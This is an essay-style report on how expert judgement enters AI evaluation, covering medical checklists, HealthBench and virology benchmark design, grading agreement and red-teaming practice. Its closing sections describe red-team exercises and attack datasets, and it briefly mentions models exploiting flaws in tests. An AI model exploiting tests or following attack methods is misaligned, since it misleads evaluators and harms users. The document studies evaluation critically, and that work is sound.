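A physician meets the conditions for some tasks and not for others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Doctors who treat acute illness see many similar patients and often learn within days whether they were right, but they get much less feedback on predictions about the distant future. Grove and colleagues found a large advantage for mechanical prediction on outcomes including suicide attempts, the length of psychiatric hospital stays and the presence of a throat infection. The throat infection result shows that familiarity with a complaint doesn't guarantee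 good judgement.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

A penetration tester works in a regular environment with fast feedback. The same attack usually works on the same flaw in the same software, and the tester soon knows whether it has worked. By Kahneman and Klein's criteria, a good tester's sense of where to look deserves considerable trust. But testers get little feedback about the flaws they miss, which may come to light years later or never, so their judgement that a system is secure deserves less trust. They may also have had little chance to learn how likely a particular criminal group is to attack.

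Someone judging unprecedented AI risks, such as whether a future model could escape its developer's control and cause a catastrophe, meets neither condition. No such event has occurred, so there have been no cases from which to learn the cues, and feedback would arrive too late to be useful. The closest evidence in Kahneman and Klein's article is Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which experienced experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task itself was impossible. Their conclusion is a reason to distrust confident predictions of catastrophe and confident reassurance equally, but not to prefer a fixed procedure, because a statistical rule would also need past cases.

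Parts of the AI assessor's work are more regular. A person who has watched hundreds of models attempt the same kind of task gets rapid feedback on how models fail, and may learn to notice when a model is exploiting a flaw in the test. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, success at this narrower task may make the assessor overconfident about the larger one.

Experts' intuition can also become part of a procedure. Klein's colleagues interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how, but by asking about particular incidents, the researchers identified the signs the nurses used, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. The researchers then wrote a training programme for new nurses. A questionnaire about general risk factors would probably have missed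 those signs.

### The Michigan checklist

Kahneman and Klein expect fixed procedures to do better than experts in two situations. One is when predictability is low, and the other is when a task is so predictable that people fail mainly through lapses of attention. For example, doctors know how to insert a central venous catheter (a tube that goes into a large vein near the heart) without causing an infection, but may skip a step when they are busy.

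Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, studied an attempt to prevent such lapses in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The programme promoted five practices:

- washing hands
- using full sterile barriers during insertion
- cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine
- avoiding the femoral vein in the groin if possible
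- removing catheters that patients no longer needed

Staff used a checklist to ensure that clinicians followed infection-control practices. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The estimated overall reduction, adjusted for differences between hospitals, was 66%.

The checklist also changed who could give orders. Pronovost and colleagues write that providers who weren't following the practices were stopped, except in emergencies. The Hospitalist's *Prevention of Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infections* specifies that the programme gave nursing staff the power to stop them. Johns Hopkins, where Peter Pronovost worked, had already required a nurse to be present whenever a doctor inserted a central line and allowed the nurse to halt the procedure, according to Today's Hospitalist's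 *How a simple checklist changed one hospitals approach to bloodstream infections*.

A nurse could stop a doctor by pointing out a missed step on the list, without claiming to know more about medicine. The fixed procedure moved formal authority over five well-understood practices from the physician to the nurse, and left the rest of the patient's treatment to the physician's judgement. It still relied on specialist knowledge, because the five practices came from recommendations by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which were based on research into infection.

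The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the checklist, because units also received a cart stocked with the necessary supplies, regular reports of their infection rates, and training for a physician and a nurse who led the work. The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, which only 19% of the hospitals had been including in their catheter kits. They did not assign units to the programme at random or observe whether staff followed the practices, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline data. However, infection-control staff independent of the units counted the infections, which made it harder for a unit to understate its infection rate.

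Later evidence suggests that the effect was real but hard to reproduce. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. It also examines an English version involving more than 200 units, where infection rates fell almost to Michigan's final level. However, units still waiting to join improved just as fast as those already taking part.

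Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 17 of the participating units. One had transformed its practices, five had strengthened existing efforts, and 11 had changed little. The recommended practices had already been government policy in England since 2007. Some staff saw the programme as another order from above, and attendance at its online meetings was poor. In Michigan, by contrast, staff from different units had met repeatedly and the state's hospital association had helped lead the work.

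### The Ontario checklist

In a World Health Organization study published in 2009, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%, after hospitals introduced a 19-item surgical checklist. Hospitals around the world adopted it quickly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The risk of death within 30 days or during the hospital stay was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Complications hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The data are compatible with anything from a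 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but not the near-halving found in the WHO study.

One possible explanation is that staff recorded the checklist as complete without using it properly. Ontario hospitals reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* casts doubt on such figures, drawing on an editorial by Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist for only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a complete checklist, though the researchers warn that these patients probably differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

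Training and authority may matter too. Apart from the WHO study, the studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer list covering care from before the operation until discharge. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special intervention or educational programme. Urbach and colleagues describe a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, who determined whether staff had completed the list. They don't mention a power to stop the operation, which the Michigan programme included.

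The two studies also measured different things. The Michigan practices targeted one kind of infection with well-known causes, and infection-control staff counted those infections directly. Surgical patients die for many reasons that no checklist can address, so even a useful one might have little visible effect on total deaths.

Finally, the earlier studies may have overstated the benefit. People sometimes perform better when they know that researchers are watching, and hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it. Urbach and colleagues included almost every hospital performing surgery in the province, which makes their result less vulnerable to this selection. The Ontario study doesn't show whether the checklist was ineffective or hospitals used it badly. Either way, the ministry's compliance figures were a poor guide to whether patients were safer. A regulator that asked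 AI companies only whether they had completed a required evaluation would face the same problem.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

Fixed tests have also corrected specialists' expectations about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the specialists expected this in 2030 or later, according to the Institute's 2025 paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. When the Institute and SecureBio tested existing models, they concluded that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, might already have reached that level.

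The specialists' error matters because their estimate of epidemic risk depended on whether AI models had abilities of this kind. The median specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained those abilities. The specialists had treated the abilities as a future possibility, but a fixed test could check for them at once. Anyone who accepted both the estimate and the test result would have had to conclude that the higher risk was already present.

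This mistake was mainly about AI, which was not their field. A virologist can judge whether an answer about a failed experiment is correct, but that skill does not help much in predicting how fast language models will improve. This is a clear case of fractionated expertise. The forecasts are no reason to doubt the specialists' knowledge of viruses, on which the test depends. The estimate of 1.5% is harder to classify because it combines biology with assumptions about who would use AI and how, and no test result can yet confirm or refute it.

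AI specialists have made similar errors in their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The Institute's regular expert panel includes computer scientists and staff of AI companies as well as economists and policy specialists. People who work on AI get fast feedback about current systems but much slower feedback about forecasts several years ahead. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, we should therefore expect such errors even from people who know the technology well.

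Forecasts of test scores are also easier to correct than forecasts of harm. In the novice laboratory trial, by contrast, the forecasting panel expected too much of AI, and part of that error concerned the specialists' own field. Evaluators who want to know what a current model can do should therefore measure it instead of asking specialists to guess.

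## How expert judgement is turned into benchmarks and grading rubrics

Specialists usually write the questions used to test a model or the criteria for marking its answers. Other people then decide how to combine those criteria, who or what applies them, and which score is good enough. The final score therefore reflects only part of what the specialists knew.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, measures how well models answer people's health questions. Physicians wrote a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for scoring an open-ended answer) for each conversation, and another model applies it. The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong.

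### Recruiting the specialists

The organisation that builds a test decides which professions count as expert, and its budget limits how many people it can involve. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians over 11 months on HealthBench, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), which proposes a cheaper alternative. SecureBio and its partner worked with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

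Each choice of experts leaves some knowledge out. If only physicians write the criteria, they may miss things a nurse or pharmacist would notice. The forecasts for the novice laboratory trial suggested that virologists may not know what beginners find difficult.

Experts' willingness to help can also depend on who is asking. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) report on 12 weeks that one of them spent inside a small team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching at a private US university. The team's domain specialists were mostly the university's teaching consultants. Several specialists said they would have been less comfortable contributing to a commercial project. One said they were often the most sceptical person about AI in the room, and were glad to be included for that reason. A company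 that recruits strangers for an hourly fee may hear less from people with such reservations.

### Writing the items

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations that OpenAI selected for difficulty, each ending with a message that the model must answer. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Most apply to a single conversation, but physicians also agreed on 34 "consensus criteria" that apply to many.

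Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test can have several correct options, and many include a laboratory image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test deliberately leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A virologist who knows which step is the main obstacle to making a weapon may therefore be unable to write a question about it.

Other knowledge is lost because specialists find it hard to put into writing. The chatbot team wanted to record real consultations between consultants and lecturers, but feared that recording would damage the trust those meetings depended on. It then tried staged conversations, but recruited only four participants and found the transcripts laborious to clean. Finally, it built a simulator in which a model played a lecturer with a problem and the consultants typed their advice.

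Eighteen consultants produced more than 130 dialogues this way. One consultant could produce only two or three at a time because the problems kept repeating. Consultants also felt that short typed replies did not convey the deeper reasoning behind their advice. The team then used a model to expand the collection to 1,000 synthetic dialogues for training the chatbot, so most of the material imitated what the consultants had typed. The team did not evaluate the new dialogues directly.

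Models increasingly write the criteria as well. In *ClinAlign* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 drafts a rubric, and physicians revise it until two of them accept it. *LiveMedBench* (2026) instructs a model to act as a "Senior Medical Examiner" and generate the rubric itself.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much work specialists must do to adapt a benchmark for another country. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, and specialist physicians accepted its proposal for 80.7% of the criteria, rewrote 4.4% from scratch, and mostly kept a plain translation for the rest. Two other physicians then reviewed every criterion without knowing who or what had written it. At least one of them objected to 5.0% of the model's drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites.

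There were only 45 rewrites, so 6.7% is three criteria, and specialists presumably rewrote the hardest ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model was better, though it suggests that specialists need not write every line themselves. However, GPT-5.5 was adapting criteria that physicians had already written, which is easier than deciding what a good answer to a frightened patient should contain.

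### Checking the items

Test builders usually ask additional specialists to check the items, then settle disputes themselves. Hisada and colleagues left the final decisions to a group of authors centred on physicians. Most of the reviewers' objections concerned the structure of criteria, medical accuracy, unclear wording or the number of points.

Checking criteria against published guidelines relies less on personal opinion. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, did this for HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark based on clinicians' own chats. Of the benchmark's 1,135 criteria, 150 concerned matters such as formatting. A passage in an authoritative guideline supported 881 of the other 985, or about 89%. Guidelines contradicted 28, did not cover 67, and reported a lack of evidence or consensus on 9. A model made these comparisons, so the paper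 allows for an error rate of up to 3%.

The 28 contradictions could be physicians' mistakes, in which case a fixed procedure would have corrected the specialists. They could also be exceptions that physicians have learned from patients and that the guideline omits. The 67 criteria without support are equally ambiguous. If the builders deleted every criterion that no guideline supported, they would remove some unfounded habits but also some of the experience for which they recruited physicians.

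### Measuring a human baseline

Evaluators often ask specialists to take the test too, so that model scores can be compared with theirs. In the 2025 version of the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that the best score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold between models released in late 2022 and April 2025.

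In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the model exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, places the Beam model among the highest-performing models on the text-only questions, on which specialists averaged 21.1%. The report counts 279 questions in the full test, down from 322 in 2025, and only 107 are text-only, so its results are not directly comparable with o3's 43.8%.

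Specialists get about four in five questions wrong on a virology test that specialists wrote, which is odd. The questions may draw on experience that few virologists share, in which case a high-scoring model would be impressive and worrying, or some of the official answers may be debatable. The average score is consistent with both explanations. Asking the virologists who missed a question whether they accept the official answer would help distinguish between them.

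The evaluator also chooses which human score to report. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's models with the average expert on the virology test, with the 80th-percentile expert on another biology test, and with the experts' most common answer on a third. These standards can differ widely. Suppose nine experts each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Their majority answer will be right about 73% of the time, so a model scoring 65% would score higher than the average expert but lower than the group.

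On HealthBench Professional, physicians' own written answers scored 43.7, while OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations, and about a third of the examples came from doctors looking for weaknesses in models, so the selection doesn't obviously favour the model. The scoring method might favour it, because a rubric gives credit for each listed item, and a long answer therefore has more chances to score than the brief reply a busy physician might consider sufficient.

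### Setting the weights

Some mistakes matter more than others, and HealthBench expresses this with weights from −10 to +10. To score an answer, the grader adds the points for every criterion it meets, including negative points for errors. The total is then divided by the largest possible number of positive points:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points

Suppose a user writes that her father's speech has suddenly become slurred and he can't lift his right arm. A simplified rubric might have four criteria, and a model's answer might meet three of them.

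| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call emergency services immediately | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Tells her to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No | 0 |
| Explains simply that this may be a stroke | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests aspirin before doctors have ruled out a bleed | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer earns 5 of 18 possible points, a score of 0.28. Without the aspirin, it would earn 13 points, a score of 0.72. If the physician had weighted the aspirin at −2 instead of −8, the score would have been 0.61, so a single judgement about severity changes the result considerably.

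Adding up the points also lets good advice cancel out dangerous advice. An answer that met all four criteria would earn 10 points and score 0.56, the same as an answer that only told her to call an ambulance. A physician would probably not consider these equally safe, but the formula cannot fail a whole answer for one error. HealthBench then averages the scores across conversations, which makes a single dangerous reply even harder to see. This concern is not only theoretical, since Hisada and colleagues cite a study of 184 criteria in which models most often failed the ones with the highest weights.

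The rubric also can't penalise an error that its author didn't foresee. If the model told the woman to give her father a drink, he might choke, but the score would not change. A physician reading the whole answer might notice the error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this weakness by inserting medical errors into answers to questions from HealthBench and other benchmarks. The existing rubrics could miss clinically important errors, particularly unexpected ones. Adding targeted criteria caught some of the missed errors but also flagged the original answers. Because the researchers inserted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how often models make them.

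### Measuring agreement between graders

Before they trust a rubric, test builders usually check whether two graders reach the same verdicts. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If most answers pass, a grader who passes everything without reading it will often agree with a careful one.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

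κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of answers and agree on 80%. If each passed a random 80% of answers, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which means the graders achieved three-eighths of the possible improvement over chance.

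These numbers are close to HealthBench's own. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) re-analysed 60,896 physicians' verdicts on whether an answer met a consensus criterion. The physicians said yes 77.0% of the time and disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had two graders, so the same formula gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

In the Japanese study, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, slightly fewer than in HealthBench, but kappa was 0.51. Those figures imply that they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, as graders would if they each passed roughly half the criteria. Their agreement was therefore stronger evidence of shared judgement than the higher percentage in HealthBench.

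Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. Differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty.

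Clearer scenarios would help, but probably not much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate considered differences of opinion, which may be worth preserving, from the random inconsistency that Goldberg found in clinicians.

### Replacing the human grader

Physicians can't mark thousands of answers each time a company changes a model, so OpenAI uses its GPT-4.1 model as the grader. OpenAI checked the grader's verdicts against the physicians' using macro-F1, which averages accuracy measures for "met" and "not met" verdicts. A grader therefore can't score well by marking every criterion as met, which would give a macro-F1 of 0.435 if 77% of criteria are met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 in a later check on a sample of the data.

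Borgohain and Mariathas report that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This supports using the model for routine marking, but it is a modest standard when physicians often disagree. The result also gives little information about which disagreements the model settles, or how. If two physicians split over an answer, the model still gives a single verdict, and the score does not include the dissenting physician's reason.

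Model graders do worse when they must supply the expertise themselves. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of model answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 made the same comparisons without a specialist's rubric.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
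|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Specialists with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

If graders pick each of two answers equally often, they will agree by chance about 50% of the time. GPT-4's 60% agreement with the psychologists would then correspond to a kappa of only 0.2. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by 4 percentage points, or one question in 25.

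People's explanations for their choices show what GPT-4 missed. A dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates. A psychologist thought one answer was harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists worried that too much detail could confuse or alarm a client. GPT-4's higher agreement with lay people may reflect training on ordinary users' preferences, though the researchers did not test this.

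The study is small and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's graders. The difference from HealthBench still makes sense. Each HealthBench criterion states what a physician considers important, so the grader only has to recognise it in the response. The general criteria proposed in *Health-SCORE* lose some of that advantage. For example, one requires that a response contain only correct facts, which a grader can check only if it already has the relevant knowledge.

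The university chatbot team used all these arrangements within a few weeks. The developers first drafted criteria from online advice and found them too generic. They then ran three workshops, each with two paid experts, who clarified the wording and the scales. The experts could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the model grader's scores, so most of their edits were minor. Some struggled to remember that they were judging the criteria and not the chatbot.

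The team next asked experts to score the chatbot's answers, but reading whole conversations and justifying each score proved too tedious. The developers took over the scoring, reasoning that after the workshops they knew roughly how an expert would apply the criteria. They also used a model grader and adjusted its instructions until its rankings were closer to the experts' and their own. The grader's rankings were therefore based partly on the developers' approximation of expert judgement. The experts' role shrank because they had too little time for the work, not because anyone meant to exclude them.

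### Choosing a pass mark

HealthBench's formula produces a score but has no threshold for a good enough score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, bases its threshold on physician-written answers. This gives specialists some influence over the threshold, but it relies on the assumption that ordinary medical practice is an adequate standard.

On tests of dangerous knowledge, the average virologist's score doesn't mark the level at which a model becomes dangerous. A model that scores lower might still explain the one step a novice is missing, and one that scores higher might give advice the novice can't carry out. Virologists could help judge whether a model's advice would help a novice succeed, but their average test score doesn't measure this.

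The developer's choice of comparison also affects how alarming a result looks. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) states that the model scored about as well as human experts on a molecular biology test, and no better than similarly capable open models. The first comparison might suggest a need for safeguards, while the second suggests that releasing the model would add little risk. Choosing between them is a policy decision that requires more than knowledge of molecular biology.

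The chatbot team used scores to decide which criteria to keep. "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important," its technical lead said. This is reasonable when comparing two chatbots, since a criterion that both always meet doesn't help tell them apart, but it would be a mistake in a safety test, where the most important requirements may be the ones that every acceptable system meets. An expert might have wanted to keep such a criterion in case a later version failed it.

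### Construct validity

A test can measure the wrong thing even when it is carefully written and consistently graded. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for this problem. They assessed each benchmark's definition of the ability being tested, choice of tasks, scoring method and justification for its claims.

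Nearly every benchmark had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27% relied at least partly on data that were easy to obtain. Only 53% offered evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

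The 29 reviewers specialised in machine learning and language processing, so they could see whether a medical benchmark defined its subject but were less equipped to judge whether its questions resembled a physician's work. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement corrected for chance was 0.524, so the percentages are approximate. The review covered conference papers up to 2024 and would have missed tests that companies released without peer review. Its findings therefore do not directly cover HealthBench or the Virology Capabilities Test, though its concepts apply to both.

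A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of an ability. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting but not manual skill, and hazardous material was deliberately left out. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later outcomes. The novice laboratory trial gave some reason to doubt that high scores on written virology questions predict success in the laboratory.

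A test has convergent validity if it gives similar results to other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if it doesn't merely track something else. For example, a virology score that rose only when general reasoning scores rose might reveal little about virology in particular. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks.

HealthBench's criteria measure whether an answer contains what physicians think it should. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether patients get better. To find that out, researchers would have to track the health of people who used models with different scores. Physicians cannot supply that evidence by writing more criteria.

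### Who controls the finished test

On an optimistic reading, turning judgement into a test extends specialists' influence. A physician can advise only a few developers in person, but anyone can apply her criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. SecureBio now publishes scores, all calculated the same way, for models from nine companies. The virologists' questions therefore affect how people see models that most of the virologists have never examined.

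On a pessimistic reading, specialists merely supply questions or criteria, and other people decide how to use them. One teaching consultant complained of giving the chatbot team "all my tips and tricks" while it was building something that might take over the work. Szymanski and colleagues point out that experts in the chatbot project were paid hourly but had little control over how their knowledge was later used. The study covers a single team at one university, and most of its experts also found the work rewarding, so it can't show how common this concern is among people who write safety tests.

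Criteria that are sound where they were written can also be wrong when they are reused elsewhere. Hisada and colleagues had the same model answers graded with translated HealthBench criteria and with criteria that physicians had adapted for Japan. The two versions agreed on the order of about 91% of pairs of models, so a ranking would have looked reliable. But on the criteria the physicians had changed, 17.7% of verdicts differed, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked the same answers again. Some translated criteria penalised advice that was correct in Japan. The original physicians had not made a mistake, but they were no longer involved and so could not point out that their criteria did not fit.

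A test spreads the judgements that specialists have already made, but it doesn't let them change those judgements or object to a new use. Whether they can do so depends mainly on who owns and runs the test. SecureBio employs specialists in virology as well as machine learning, runs its own tests and can revise them. Its AI team tripled in size in 2025, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). These specialists have gained standing by also becoming specialists in evaluation, but the 57 virologists who helped with the questions have not necessarily gained any. OpenAI controls the official version of HealthBench, chose its grader and develops models that the test evaluates.

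Builders can give specialists more control without asking them to mark every answer. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance how a team will use their contributions and bringing them back regularly to review the system. Hisada and colleagues gave physicians the final say over criteria and weights, and published the reasons for their changes. Even a physician who had no part in writing the test can therefore see why a criterion is there and, if she disagrees with it, propose a different one.

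## Who decides what red teams look for

When specialists red team an AI system, somebody else has usually chosen the harms they should look for, the kind of user they should imitate and the results that count. They still seem to have more freedom than a benchmark would give them. A pharmacist who is trying to make a medical chatbot fail, for example, can follow her own suspicions and change direction when an answer surprises her. But if she finds something outside the limits set for her, she may have nowhere to report it.

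### Scoping an exercise

Suppose a company wants a red team to test a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. The organisers start with a list of harms, which might include dangerous doses and leaks of personal information but omit reassuring answers that persuade a seriously ill person to delay seeking care.

Red teams also have to assume a kind of user. A security engineer would probably imagine someone seeking dangerous information, while a pharmacist might worry more about a confused, well-meaning patient who leaves out an important detail. Tests designed around a determined attacker are a poor guide to how often ordinary patients will get bad advice. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly warn, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, about using red-team data to estimate how often a model fails in normal use. They observed three public events and interviewed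 26 people who work on red teaming or had taken part in it, mostly in 2023.

The organisers then recruit testers. Singh and colleagues distinguish expertise in AI, expertise in a field such as medicine, and cultural expertise, which means knowing from experience what a particular group would find harmful. Their interviewees disagreed about which matters most. A specialist in AI governance complained that companies recruit members of the public who have no training in testing. A physician who also works on machine learning said, in effect, that only someone who practises medicine knows where a medical model is likely to fail. Both could be right, because a tester has to provoke a failure and recognise it.

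Finally, the organisers write instructions and decide what counts as a finding. People largely agree that a model shouldn't leak private information, but they disagree about whether an answer is fair, so the organisers' criterion matters more when judging fairness. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the organisers of a public exercise at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference counted behaviour as a flaw only if it significantly violated the model card. This document described how the model and its safeguards were supposed to behave. Participants also had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad output, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

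Requiring repeated failures screened out flukes. But judging flaws against the card gave the people who wrote it, usually the developer's employees, a large say in what outsiders could report. A participant who found a serious harm that the card didn't cover would have struggled to prove a violation.

### Fixed lists and open instructions

At DEF CON a year earlier, organisers had asked participants to find 21 types of problem, including bias and factual errors, in models from eight developers. A list like this makes it more likely that someone will check for each known problem, but it can also narrow the search. An interviewee whom Singh and colleagues call Paras said that testers "often lean back on that list" even when organisers encourage them to go beyond it, and bring back more examples of what is already on it.

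In 2022, Anthropic asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to make a model behave badly and let them judge what was harmful. With such open instructions, workers can find harms that the organisers hadn't considered, and a worker in one country doesn't have to apply the values of a developer in another. But some workers reused one template with a few words changed, because they earned more by finishing quickly.

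Instructions can't supply knowledge testers lack. GNAReddy, a community college student at the 2023 event, asked a model about her small home town in India. According to Singh and colleagues, the model gave a vague, invented answer. Factual errors were already on the list of 21 problems, but few of the other participants could have thought of that question or noticed that the answer was empty.

The people Singh and colleagues quote describe their worries about the field, but the quotations don't show how common each worry is. One of the two organisations behind the report was a community partner in the 2023 event, which may have made Singh and colleagues more favourable to public exercises. They still concede that such events might not meet security professionals' need to discover new kinds of failure.

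### The people who build red-teaming datasets

Many red teams use datasets of prompts that someone else wrote to provoke harmful answers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse these datasets. To recruit them, the researchers searched two websites where people share data and papers, ranked the projects by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited 76 people. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and focused on the participant's published work.

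Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through the enormous number of possible prompts. They wanted to find as many successful attacks as possible, of as many different kinds as possible, at a reasonable cost. A common measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that produce a harmful answer ÷ all attempts

The other two participants had a background in language processing and treated red teaming as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or a model contradicting itself. They compared the model's output with labels fixed in advance.

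Red teamers, like people checking labels, need a definition of harm, because without one they can't tell when an attack has succeeded. Ten participants reused existing datasets and usually adopted the definitions that came with them. Some also used automatic classifiers to select prompts or grade answers, which meant adopting the classifiers' definitions as well. One participant considered his dataset representative because it covered every category in a published taxonomy of risks, but such a dataset can still miss harms that the taxonomy omits.

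The same problem arose when participants made their own choices. One used mostly prompts about illegal activity because he thought these mattered more than fake news about celebrities. Another, building a dataset about social stigmas, asked people for examples and read earlier papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. These decisions may be sensible, but someone who later downloads the dataset sees only the prompts that were kept.

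Even within a list, the prompts may be unevenly spread. A participant who reused BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm, found that most of its harmful requests were rewordings of one another. Such repetition can distort the attack success rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts are variations on ten requests that a model has learned to refuse, and the model gives a harmful answer to all of the other 100. The attack success rate is 10%, even though the model failed on every request except those ten.

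### What the datasets leave out

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that these practices tend to leave out the context in which people use a model, the type of interaction and the particular people who might suffer harm.

Whether an answer is harmful can depend on context. One participant working abroad couldn't decide how to label prompts about smoking cannabis because the law was different in his home country. Another pointed out that a model may respond to a request for a weapon with fictional or wrong instructions. A grader then has to decide whether answering at all is harmful, or only giving information that works. Judging whether it works requires someone who knows the subject. A participant with a machine-learning background thought that only professionals could assess material about poison gas.

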